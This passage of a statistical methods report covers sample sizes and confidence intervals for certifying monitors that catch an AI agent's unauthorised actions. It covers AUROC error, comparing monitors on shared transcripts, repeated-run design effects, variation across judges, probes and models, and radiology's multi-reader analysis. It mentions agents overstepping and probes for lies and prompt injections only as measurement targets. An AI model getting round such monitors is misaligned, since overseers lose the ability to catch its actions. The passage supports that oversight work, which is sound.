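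Since θ(1−θ) is never more than 1/4, the standard error is at most 1/(2√N) at any AUROC. Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, use this bound to decide which prediction tasks have enough data. The bound is 0.041 when the smaller class has 150 cases and 0.079 when it has 40. It is easy to apply to any published AUROC but very loose for a good monitor. With 50 positives it is 0.071, more than three times the Hanley–McNeil figure at an AUROC of 0.95.

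Even these limits rely on the estimate following a bell curve to turn a standard error into an interval. Agarwal and colleagues avoid that too. Changing the score of one positive can move the AUROC by at most 1/m, and changing one negative by at most 1/n, which is enough to prove a guarantee for any sample size and any distribution. The price is high, as the numbers for a margin of 0.02 at a true AUROC of 0.95 show:

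| What the calculation assumes | Positives, with as many negatives | Positives, with unlimited negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curves of equal width | 188 | 94 |
| Exponential scores (Hanley and McNeil) | 245 | 223 |
| Obuchowski's formula | 308 | 223 |
| Worst case for an AUROC of 0.95 | 457 | 457 |
| Worst case for any AUROC, 1/(2√N) | 2,401 | 2,401 |
| Guarantee from Agarwal and colleagues | 9,223 | 4,612 |

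About 250 to 300 examples of each class is reasonable for a first plan, or closer to 457 if the monitor may have a blind spot. A pilot test can then replace the assumption with data.

### Estimating the error from the data

Once the company has scores, it no longer needs to guess their shape. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, introduced the method that most studies now use. It gives each transcript a share of its own. For a positive, this is the share of negatives that it outscores, and for a negative, the share of positives that outscore it. The variance of the AUROC is then

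(variance of the positives' shares)/m + (variance of the negatives' shares)/n.

In the table of ten transcripts, the four positives have shares of 1, 1, 0.833 and 0.583, and the six negatives have shares of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 1, 1 and 1. Both groups average 0.854, which is the AUROC. The shares have a variance of 0.0388 among the positives and 0.0401 among the negatives, so the variance of the AUROC is 0.0388/4 + 0.0401/6 = 0.0164, and the standard error is 0.128. The 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 1.10, so we can learn almost nothing about the monitor from ten transcripts.

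### Comparing two monitors on the same transcripts

Suppose the company is choosing between two monitors, one with a true AUROC of 0.95 and the other 0.92. Testing both on the same set of transcripts requires far fewer labels than testing each on a separate set, because some transcripts are hard for both monitors. If the sample contains many of these, both measured AUROCs fall and the difference between them changes little.

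The variance of the difference is

v₁ + v₂ − 2r√(v₁v₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two AUROCs and r is the correlation between them. Separate samples have a correlation of zero. Hanley and McNeil explained how to account for the correlation in *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), using a table that assumes bell curves. DeLong and colleagues' method needs no such table. It estimates the correlation from the transcripts' shares, by checking whether those with low shares under one monitor also have low shares under the other.

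Take a correlation of 0.6 and the Hanley–McNeil variances. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, the standard errors of the two AUROCs are 0.016 and 0.020. The standard error of the difference is 0.026 with separate samples and 0.017 with a shared one. To have 80% power to detect the difference of 0.03 in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the company needs:

- 578 positives and 578 negatives for each monitor if the samples are separate, or 2,312 labels in total;
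- 241 positives and 241 negatives if both monitors score the same transcripts, or 482 labels in total.

Labelling one set instead of two cuts the 2,312 examples by half, and the correlation cuts the remainder by more than half. Detecting a smaller gap takes many more examples. The 0.01 gap between Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe and best action-only monitor would take about 600 positives and 600 negatives at the same correlation.

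The correlation in the formula is between the two AUROC estimates, and it is usually a little lower than the correlation between the monitors' scores. In Shu and Zou's simulations with equal spread in both groups, score correlations of 0.5 and 0.8 led to AUROC correlations of 0.42 and 0.71. The company can estimate the correlation from a pilot test. Without one, it can assume zero, which is safe but may mean labeling more data than necessary. For two ways of analysing heart scans with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.80, Shu and Zou needed 127 patients to show a difference of at least 0.05 if the correlation was 0.8, and 434 if they assumed it was zero.

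Even when two methods score the same examples, the sample can be too small to show which is better. Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, had a language model score 100 conference papers using a detailed reviewing procedure and a one-paragraph prompt. The procedure separated rejected papers from accepted ones with an AUROC of 0.87, and the prompt did so with an AUROC of 0.80. The interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.16. Georgantas calculated that 100 papers gave 80% power only for differences of about 0.10 or more, and so claimed neither that the procedure was better nor that the two were equivalent.

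### Small samples and scores near 1

Good monitors have AUROCs close to 1, where the usual symmetric confidence interval works badly. If a monitor scores 0.98 on 50 positives and 50 negatives, the Hanley–McNeil standard error is 0.014 and the interval runs from 0.952 to 1.008. The upper limit is impossible because an AUROC can't exceed 1, but the error in the lower limit is more serious because a certificate depends on that limit. When the estimate is near 1, the true AUROC can be much further below it than above it, so a symmetric interval doesn't extend low enough.

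One remedy is to calculate the interval on the logit scale, which has no upper limit. This means replacing θ with ln(θ/(1−θ)) and dividing the standard error of θ by θ(1−θ). In the example, the logit of 0.98 is 3.89 and its standard error is 0.73, so the interval runs from 2.46 to 5.33, which converts back to an AUROC of 0.921 to 0.995. The company could claim an AUROC above 0.92, but not above 0.95.

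Shu and Zou computed intervals on the logit scale using DeLong's variance and found that they contained the true AUROC close to 95% of the time, even with 63 cases. They tested only true AUROCs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so their results don't establish that the method works as well at 0.98.

Many researchers use the bootstrap instead. They randomly draw a new sample of the same size from their own transcripts, with replacement, and calculate its AUROC. After thousands of repetitions, the percentile bootstrap takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This interval never exceeds 1, but it can be too narrow because the bootstrap only reuses transcripts already in the sample. Suppose a monitor gives very low scores to 3% of positives. About one in five samples of 50 positives will contain none of these, so their resamples will contain none either.

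The BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated) bootstrap shifts the ends of the interval to correct for bias and skew. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), BCa intervals contained the true AUROC more often than percentile intervals at all nine sample sizes tested. In Georgantas's simulations, 95% BCa intervals contained the true value 94% of the time, while percentile intervals contained it too rarely.

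For simple proportions, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found BCa reliable only when the true rate was below 0.9 and the sample was larger than 50. An AUROC is not a simple proportion, but this result is a reason for caution when using BCa for monitors with an AUROC above 0.9.

If every positive outscores every negative, no version of the bootstrap gives a useful confidence interval, because every resample also has an AUROC of 1. DeLong's standard error is zero and the logit of the AUROC is infinite, so those methods fail too. The company can instead pair each positive with a different negative and apply the zero-failure rule. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, this gives 100 independent pairs, all ranked correctly, which shows with 95% confidence that the AUROC is above 0.97. With 50 of each, the lower limit is 0.94.

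### What the AUROC hides

Hanley and McNeil noted that two ROC curves can cross and still have the same area. One monitor is then better at strict thresholds and the other at lenient ones.

Three hypothetical monitors, A, B and C, produce scores that follow bell curves. Scores for negatives have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for positives have a higher mean μ and a standard deviation σ of 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. The AUROC is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below μ/√(1+σ²), a formula that *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* gives for tests of human perception. With means of 1.84 for A, 2.33 for B and 3.68 for C, all three monitors have an AUROC of 0.95.

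| False-alarm rate | Recall of A (σ = 0.5) | Recall of B (σ = 1) | Recall of C (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 93% | 92% |
| 10% | 87% | 85% | 88% |
| 1% | 16% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 22% | 62% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 3.09. Monitor A's positives cluster around 1.84, and almost none reach the threshold. Monitor C's positives vary so much that most exceed it, though some score lower than a typical negative. If reviewers can handle only ten false alarms in 10,000 harmless runs, monitor C catches about a hundred times as many unauthorised actions as monitor A.

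The monitor with the higher AUROC can even be the worse choice. If monitor C's AUROC were 0.93 instead of 0.95, its recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would still be 54%, more than twice monitor B's. A larger test would make a company more confident that B has the higher AUROC, and if the company compared only AUROCs, it would choose the monitor that catches fewer unauthorised actions.

Defenders of the AUROC can reply that it is still useful for comparing monitors, especially early on. A company can estimate it with a few hundred negatives, before deciding how many false alarms its reviewers can handle. Finding the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% takes far more negatives, since on average fewer than one in a few hundred would score above that threshold.

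Comparisons by AUROC can also carry over from one setting to another. Pollet and McDermott tested 12 algorithms that predict events from patients' medical records, in four settings (two datasets, each with two kinds of task). Between any two settings, 76% to 92% of the pairs of algorithms kept the same order by average AUROC. This supports using the AUROC to narrow a list of candidates, although they tested only medical predictions and didn't check whether the same algorithms also had the best recall at strict thresholds. A company that will run its monitor at a strict threshold should keep more than the top scorer on its shortlist and compare recall at that threshold, which takes many more negatives. Obuchowski's sample-size program lets the user plan for either measure.

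## Repeated runs, shared tasks and differences between models

The sample sizes above assume independent transcripts, and the company may have few of those. Suppose it can write only 30 tasks in which its agent takes an unauthorised action. To get more positives, it runs the agent 40 times on each task, for 1,200 transcripts. If these were independent, catching all 1,200 would show with 95% confidence, by the zero-failure rule, that the miss rate is below 0.25%. But the 40 runs of a task share the same files and instructions, so a monitor that misses the action in one run is likely to miss it in others.

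### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the results of runs of the same task are. If each miss counts as 1 and each catch as 0, ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same task. It is also the share of the total variance that lies between tasks rather than between runs of one task. ρ is 0 when the result of one run does not help predict the result of another, and 1 when every run of a task has the same result, in which case 40 runs provide no more information than one. A monitor with a 10% miss rate would have a ρ of 0.3 if, for instance, it missed 37% of the runs on 27% of the tasks and none on the others.

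The variance of an average over m runs of one task is the sum of m variances and m(m−1) covariances, divided by m². If each result has variance σ², this comes to

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m−1)ρ].

Independent runs would give a variance of σ²/m. The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of transcripts by it gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent transcripts that would be equally precise. With 40 runs per task and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7. The company's 1,200 transcripts are therefore equivalent to about 94 independent ones, and the true standard error is 3.6 times what the usual formula gives. If the monitor catches everything, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 3.1% instead of 0.25%.

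More runs would hardly help. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of tasks divided by ρ, here 30/0.3 = 100. To reach the 299 that a 1% limit requires, the company needs more tasks:

| Runs per task | Tasks needed for an effective sample of 299 (ρ = 0.3) | Transcripts to label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 2 | 195 | 390 |
| 5 | 132 | 660 |
| 10 | 111 | 1,110 |
| 40 | 95 | 3,800 |

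Running each task several times can still save money if tasks are expensive to write. When a new task costs c times as much as running and labelling one more transcript, the cheapest number of runs per task is √(c(1−ρ)/ρ). For c = 20 and ρ = 0.3, that is about seven. The company would then need 120 tasks and 840 transcripts, at roughly half the cost of 299 tasks with one run each.

These calculations require a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a test with no misses because the results have no variance to divide between tasks and runs. The company can borrow a value from a similar test in which the monitor made mistakes. Otherwise, the safe choice is to assume ρ = 1 and count only tasks. Thirty tasks without a miss then give an upper limit of 9.5% on the miss rate.

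### How large the correlation is in practice

Benchmarks for language models have the same problem, because many of their questions come in groups. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) proposed using the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. For every pair of questions in the same group, it multiplies the two scores' distances from the overall average. It adds up these products, counting each pair twice, and divides by the square of the number of questions. The result is added to the square of the ordinary standard error, and the square root of that total is the clustered standard error. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The method needs no separate estimate of ρ.

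Miller compared the two standard errors on three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM contains the same mathematics problems in ten languages. The last two columns below follow from Miller's ratios and are approximate for DROP and RACE-H because the number of questions per passage varies.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error / ordinary error | Effective sample size | Implied ρ |
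|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,900 | 0.09 |

A ρ of 0.3 is therefore plausible for runs of the same coding task, but the range is wide enough that the company should measure its own ρ.

Rewording a task doesn't make it a new one either. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests whether further training has changed a model's behaviour. One of its prompt sets has 30 questions, each in six wordings. Kaplan treats these as 30 independent units, not 180, and resamples whole questions when calculating intervals. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that can do the same for repeated runs. Kaplan also compares two samples from the same unchanged model, which should show no difference. The company could run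 this check on its monitor. If two batches of runs from the same agent give miss rates that differ by more than the calculated error allows, the calculation has missed a source of variation.

### More runs or more tasks

Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts. With n questions and K answers to each, it is

(variance between questions + variance between answers to one question / K) / n.

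More answers per question reduce only the second part of the variance. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the two parts are 1/12 and 1/6 with one answer per question, so ρ is 1/3. A second answer to each question then cuts the total variance by a third, and four answers cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

The balance changes when two systems are compared. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise, and measures both for many pairs of models on the same questions. Much of the data noise cancels in the difference, as it does when two monitors score the same transcripts, and the remainder was usually smaller than the prediction noise. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by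 11 percentage points to reach significance if each answers a separate sample of questions once. Using the same questions lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Repeated runs therefore help much more in choosing between two monitors than in certifying one. Wang's data all come from tests of whether answers are correct, so the proportions may differ for monitors. Unlike two agents, two monitors can read the same transcript, so some of the variation between runs also cancels when the two are compared.

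An interval based only on reruns does not account for the choice of tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for agents, reports intervals of this kind. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) reanalysed the benchmark's ranking of 17 models. The published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of adjacent models. When Messing accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

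Single runs are also unreliable for judging individual tasks. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is). Depending on the model, the decision to refuse, comply or partly comply varied between runs for 18% to 28% of the prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the majority of repeated runs 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% at the lowest temperature and 90.3% at the highest. Some of the disagreement came from the judge that classified the responses. In one model's results at the lowest temperature, the judge accounted for at least 9 of the 81 prompts with varying decisions.

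The company should therefore label each run separately. A task that led the agent to overstep once may not do so again, so copying the first label to the other 39 runs would label some negatives as positives. Larsen's results also show why extra runs do little to improve the estimate of an average rate. For each model, at least 72% of the prompts led to the same decision all 20 times, so most of the additional runs repeated the first result.

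### Changing the monitor's model or prompt

A language-model monitor consists of a model and a prompt, and the company could have chosen a different model or prompt. Messing's main experiment measures how much these choices matter for judges, which do almost the same job as monitors. Three language models judged whether 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, were safe. Messing varied the wording of the judges' instructions and repeated each judgement.

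The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score. Disagreement between judges about particular responses added 16.7%, and differences between responses in the same hazard category added 20.8%. The wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5% by itself, but the combination of wording and judge contributed 12.4%. The same wording could make one judge stricter and another more lenient, and no wording made all the judges stricter.

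Collecting more responses doesn't reduce the variance from the choice of judge or from the interaction between judge and wording. Together these make up 56% of the total variance, so an unlimited number of responses would lower the standard error by only about a quarter. Averaging over three judges and three wordings lowered the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. In this experiment and another on political ideology, the ordinary standard error was 53% to 70% smaller than Messing's corrected one, so the usual intervals should have been two to three times as wide.

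Larger samples can make the usual intervals less reliable. Using votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers, Messing calculated 95% intervals from one judge with one prompt to estimate the average result over three judges and five prompts. The intervals were reasonably reliable with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for the one judge and prompt.

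Whether this variation counts as error depends on what the company claims. If it certifies one model with one prompt, the monitor is a fixed factor, and the results of other monitors are irrelevant. If the certificate is also meant to cover later versions, the monitor is a random factor, a sample from a larger population, and the company can't estimate how much versions differ by testing only one.

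Prompts can also fail. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, four wordings of the prompt gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing excluded that wording, but counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. The company should rerun its test after any edit to the monitor's prompt.

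### How probes vary between monitored models

The most detailed evidence on differences between monitored models comes from probes. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes on 20 open models from five families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). For each model, they used ten training sets ranging from 32 to a million labels, repeated the training with three random seeds, and tested every probe on 36,000 examples.

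The six tasks cover false statements, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. The examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, the harmful request is about which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes, and the harmless one is about "stage money". This prevents a probe from succeeding just by recognising suspicious topics.

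Wu and Wei measure probe error, defined as 1 − AUROC, so random scores give an error of 0.5. Their first law describes the floor, the lowest error that a probe reaches with plenty of training labels:

E(N) = A × N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The constants A and α depend on the model family, the task and the type of probe. For the seven models of the Qwen2.5 family, on the task of detecting false statements, A is 0.15 and α is 0.22. Each doubling of model size therefore multiplies the error by 0.86. The measured error fell from 0.18 for the smallest model to 0.056 for the largest.

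The second law describes how quickly the error approaches the floor as the number of training labels, D, increases:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N).

The last fraction is the share of the distance from 0.5 to the floor that the probe's error still has to fall. It equals one half when D = B/√N, so larger models need fewer labels to get halfway to the floor. For Qwen2.5, B is 3,400. The 7B model (7.6 billion parameters) has a floor of 0.095, and with 10,000 labels the law predicts an error of 0.14. The measured error was somewhat higher, falling to 0.15 only at about 16,000 labels.

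When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the 0.5B model needed 8,200 labels to cover half the distance and the 72B model needed 240. The decline between them was uneven, with 975 labels for the 3B model, 2,132 for 7B, 846 for 14B and 1,356 for 32B. The single constant B smooths this out, giving about 4,900 labels for the smallest model and 400 for the largest. The law is a rough guide to how many training labels a probe needs, but it doesn't estimate how many test labels are needed for a certificate.

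Random variation in the test set can't explain the differences between models. The 36,000 prompt-injection examples aren't fully independent, because they consist of 1,800 pairs of requests, with each request placed in ten different documents or messages. But even if each set of ten counted as one example, an AUROC of 0.90 would have a margin of error of only about 0.01. The false-statement task is harder to judge. Its statements cover 37 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and political parties, and the test uses only kinds that are absent from the training data. The results are less precise for new kinds of fact than for the kinds tested.

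Most of the variation within the Qwen2.5 family follows model size. The seven floors on the fitted line have a standard deviation of 0.04, but every measured error was within 0.012 of the line. The company knows a new model's size before testing it, so it can use the line to predict the error. Wu and Wei tested this approach by fitting the first law to the smaller models of a family and predicting the error of the next size up. Across families, tasks and both types of probe, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. These predictions are useful for planning, but a claim to know the AUROC to within 0.02 would have been wrong more than a quarter of the time.

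Model families differ even at the same size. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the five fitted lines give errors from 0.057 to 0.106 (AUROCs from 0.94 to 0.89), and the standard deviation of these errors is 0.019. The effect of size also differs between families. Doubling a model's size multiplies the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 but by 0.93 in Ministral-3. A company that switches to another developer's model therefore can't rely on the line fitted to the previous developer's models.

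Which type of probe is better can also depend on the amount of training data. Wu and Wei compared a simple probe, which reads one layer of the model at the last token (a word or part of a word), with a larger one that reads every layer at every token. On Qwen2.5-32B, the simple probe was better with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and the larger one was better with more. The laws, fitted to smaller models, had predicted that this change would happen at 9,300 labels.

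The main results concern base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants or agents. When Wu and Wei probed the finished Qwen2.5 models, the laws fitted to base models predicted too high an error in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average. The finished models were easier to probe, but a prediction that far off would be useless for a certificate. The laws are also too imprecise for strict limits on the miss rate. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the fitted miss rates for the larger type of probe were typically off by 2 to 6 percentage points, while the company wants to certify a miss rate below 1%.

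Training a monitor for each model may reduce the variation between models. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that predict whether a model changed its answer because of an intervention, such as a hint from the user. Without training, the monitors' AUROCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.80 across four models. After training on each model's own runs, they ranged from 0.96 to 0.98. Each monitor was built from the model it watched, so the range without training reflects both differences between the monitored models and differences in how well each model could act as a monitor.

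### Training the same probe again

Two probes that monitor the same model can differ because training involves random choices, controlled by a number called the seed, and because the probes may be trained on different samples of examples. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to detect lies by four large language models. The AUROC had a median standard deviation of 0.0081 across seeds and 0.0071 across samples of training data. With 100 training labels, the standard deviation reached 0.131 in the worst case.

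The standard deviation of 0.0081 between seeds is close to the company's standard error of 0.0102, which came from 245 positives and 245 negatives at an AUROC of 0.95 and gave a margin of 0.02. If the company wants to certify its training method rather than one finished probe, it must include the variation between seeds. The combined standard error is √(0.0102² + 0.0081²) = 0.0130, which widens the margin to 0.026. More test transcripts would reduce only the first term. To reduce the second, the company has to train the probe several times. Google DeepMind has compared probes over as many as 100 seeds.

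Training runs can be correlated too. Goyal and colleagues found that treating their 64 runs as independent made the intervals too narrow by a median factor of 2.1. At that median, the 64 runs provide about as much information as 15 independent ones.

A probe's scores can vary more between seeds when it is tested on unfamiliar data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that estimate how uncertain a language model is. When the test task differed from the training tasks, one probe's score had a standard deviation of 0.10 across five seeds on a single dataset, and 0.05 when averaged over three datasets. The score is not an AUROC, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Goyal and colleagues. For Wu and Wei's harmful-request task, the median standard deviation across seeds was 0.0003. A company that trains a probe on staged incidents and then monitors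 real work is closer to the case where the tasks differ, so it should test probes trained with several seeds on data that resemble the real work.

### Which variation more transcripts can reduce

More transcripts can't make up for testing too few model families. Suppose the company wants to know the average AUROC over all families, and families differ as much as the five in Wu and Wei's study, with a standard deviation of 0.019. Even with unlimited transcripts, an average over five families has a standard error of 0.019/√5 = 0.0085. Because the standard deviation is estimated from only five values, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors, or 0.024, to each side. This exceeds the company's target of 0.02.

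The table lists the sources of variation separately. A real test mixes them, and radiologists have a method for separating them.

| Source of variation | Evidence on its size | Do more transcripts reduce it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Grouped questions made Miller's standard errors 1.1 to 3 times as large | Only if they come from new tasks | Comparing monitors on the same tasks |
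| The agent's randomness on one task | A single run matched the majority 92.5% of the time for one of Larsen's models | Yes, including repeated runs | Comparing monitors on the same transcripts |
| The monitor's randomness on one transcript | Judge noise explained at least 9 of 81 unstable prompts in one of Larsen's tests | Yes | Scoring each transcript several times |
| Seed and training sample of a probe | Median standard deviations of 0.008 and 0.007 in AUROC for Goyal and colleagues | No | Training the probe several times |
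| Language model used as the monitor | 44% of the variance in Messing's safety test | No | Testing or averaging several models |
| Prompt of the monitor | Under 0.5% of that variance alone, 12% in combination with the judge | No | Testing or averaging several prompts |
| Monitored model | AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.94 across Wu and Wei's five families at 8 billion parameters | No | Testing more models, or predicting from size within a family |

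## How radiology separates reader variation from case variation

In 1993, the physician Carolyn Van Dyke and colleagues presented a comparison of two kinds of MRI scan for finding a tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's largest artery. Cine scans play as a short film, while spin-echo scans are still images. Five radiologists each read both kinds of scan for the same 114 patients, 45 with a tear and 69 without, and rated every scan from 1 (definitely no tear) to 5 (definitely a tear). Smith and Hillis (2025), in *MRMCaov for R User Guide*, give the resulting AUROCs:

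| Radiologist | Cine | Spin-echo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.859 | 0.905 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.904 | 0.922 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.973 | 0.999 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.930 | 0.100 |
| Average | 0.897 | 0.941 | 0.044 |

All five radiologists did better with spin-echo scans. But a hospital choosing between the methods wants to know what would happen with other radiologists and other patients, and either could change the result.

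An ordinary t-test on the five differences gives a standard error of 0.015. It treats the differences as independent, but an unusual group of patients would shift all five at once. The single-reader methods for the AUROC have the opposite fault, since they account for the choice of patients but not the choice of radiologist. Multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) methods account for both, and give a standard error of 0.021. A test in which several monitors score the same transcripts has the same structure.

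### Two methods that turned out to be one

Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz published the first widely used MRMC analysis in 1992. They removed one patient at a time and recalculated each AUROC. With c patients, a patient's "pseudovalue" is c times the full AUROC minus (c−1) times the AUROC without that patient, so it measures how much the patient contributed. This gives one number for every combination of patient, reader and method, and an ordinary analysis of variance can divide the variation among the three.

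In 1995, Obuchowski and Rockette proposed a model of the AUROCs themselves, with errors that are correlated because the readers evaluate the same patients. Stephen Hillis and his colleagues later showed that the two methods are equivalent if they use the same AUROC estimates and Obuchowski and Rockette's covariances come from the same leave-one-out procedure.

Hillis also corrected faults in the original method. According to Hillis and Berbaum, in *Recent Developments in the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz (DBM) Procedure for Multireader ROC Study Analysis*, that method could produce accuracy estimates outside the possible range, and it distorted the rate of false positives by dropping terms that looked small in the data. The combined method is still in use, and *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions* (2026), a study of dental X-rays, calls it the standard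 approach.

### The Obuchowski–Rockette model

The model describes the measured AUROC of reader j with method i as a sum:

θ̂_ij = μ + τ_i + R_j + (τR)_ij + ε_ij

- μ is the overall average.
- τ_i is the effect of the method. It is a fixed factor, because the study is only about these two methods.
- R_j is the reader's general skill, which raises or lowers the AUROC equally for both methods. It varies between readers with variance σ²_R.
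- (τR)_ij is the interaction between method and reader. It is positive if the method suits this reader better than it suits most others, and has variance σ²_TR.
- ε_ij is the error from testing on one particular sample of patients, plus the reader's own inconsistency. Its variance is σ²_ε.

A reader's true difference between the methods is the difference they would show over a very large number of patients. The interaction variance σ²_TR equals half the variance of these true differences across readers. For Van Dyke's data, the estimate of σ²_TR is 0.0002, so the true differences have a standard deviation of 0.02. If the average benefit of spin-echo scans is 0.044, about 95% of radiologists would gain between 0.005 and 0.083.

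In a standard analysis of variance, the errors would be independent. Here every AUROC depends on the same patients, so the model has three covariances:

- Cov1 links the errors of one reader using two different methods.
- Cov2 links the errors of two readers using the same method.
- Cov3 links the errors of two readers using different methods.

In Van Dyke's study, the corresponding correlations were 0.43, 0.43 and 0.30. Two radiologists looking at the same cine scans made more similar errors than two looking at different kinds of scan. One would expect this if some patients are hard to diagnose on cine scans but not on the other kind.

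### The variance of the difference

To compare the methods, the analyst averages the AUROCs over J readers for each method and subtracts one average from the other. The overall mean μ cancels, and so does each reader's general skill, R_j, because the same readers use both methods. Only the interactions and the errors contribute to the variance of the difference.

For one reader, the difference between two interactions has variance 2σ²_TR. Interactions are independent across readers, so averaging over J readers reduces the variance to 2σ²_TR/J.

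The errors take two steps. The difference between one reader's two errors has variance 2(σ²_ε − Cov1). For two readers, the covariance between their differences is

Cov2 − Cov3 − Cov3 + Cov2 = 2(Cov2 − Cov3).

An average over J readers contains J of these variances and J(J−1) of these covariances, all divided by J². Adding the interaction part gives

variance = (2/J) × [σ²_TR + σ²_ε − Cov1 + (J−1)(Cov2 − Cov3)].

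The factor J−1 arises for the same reason as the factor m−1 in the design effect for repeated runs of a task, because readers who share patients provide overlapping information, just as runs that share a task do.

Rearranging the formula shows what more readers and more patients can each achieve. The variance is the sum of three parts:

- 2σ²_TR/J, which falls only with more readers;
- 2(Cov2 − Cov3), which falls only with more patients;
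- (2/J)(σ²_ε − Cov1 − Cov2 + Cov3), which falls with either.

More patients help because σ²_ε and the covariances are all roughly proportional to one over the number of patients, while σ²_TR doesn't depend on it. For Van Dyke's study, the estimates are σ²_TR = 0.000200, σ²_ε = 0.000802, Cov1 = 0.000347, Cov2 = 0.000344 and Cov3 = 0.000239. The variance is

(2/5) × [0.000200 + 0.000802 − 0.000347 + 4 × 0.000105] = 0.00043,

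and its square root is the standard error of 0.021. Nearly half of this variance would remain even with unlimited radiologists, because they would all be reading the same 114 patients. About a fifth would remain with unlimited patients and the same number of radiologists.

### Estimating the components

The analyst first estimates the error variance and the three covariances, holding the readers fixed and asking how the AUROCs would change with different patients. There are three common ways to do this:

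- The jackknife leaves out one patient at a time and recalculates all ten AUROCs. If two of them tend to rise and fall together, their errors are correlated.
- The bootstrap resamples the patients and measures how the AUROCs vary together across the resamples.
- DeLong's method compares each patient's share of correctly ranked pairs under different readers and methods.

The analyst then averages the results to get a single σ²_ε and a single value for each covariance, and estimates σ²_TR by subtraction. Half the variance of the five observed differences is 0.000551. If the radiologists' true differences were all equal, random error alone would still make this quantity average σ²_ε − Cov1 − Cov2 + Cov3, or 0.000351. The remaining 0.000200 is the estimate of σ²_TR. When the subtraction gives a negative number, analysts usually set the estimate to zero.

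Hillis, Smith and Chen (2022) note in *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* that the jackknife, the bootstrap and DeLong's method all approach the right answer as samples grow but are not exactly unbiased. They also describe an unbiased alternative. The choice of method made almost no difference for Van Dyke's data. In Smith and Hillis's guide, the p-value is 0.051 with both DeLong's method and the unbiased one, and 0.052 with the jackknife.

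The method used to calculate the AUROC can matter much more. When Smith and Hillis fitted smooth curves based on bell-shaped distributions instead of counting pairs, the p-value rose to 0.13. One radiologist's spin-echo ratings separated the two groups so well that the fitted curve had an AUROC of exactly 1.

The jackknife also works for other measures, including recall at a fixed threshold. When a rating of 3 or more counts as positive, average recall is 82% with cine scans and 92% with spin-echo scans. The 95% interval for the difference is 2 to 18 percentage points.

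### Gallas's alternative

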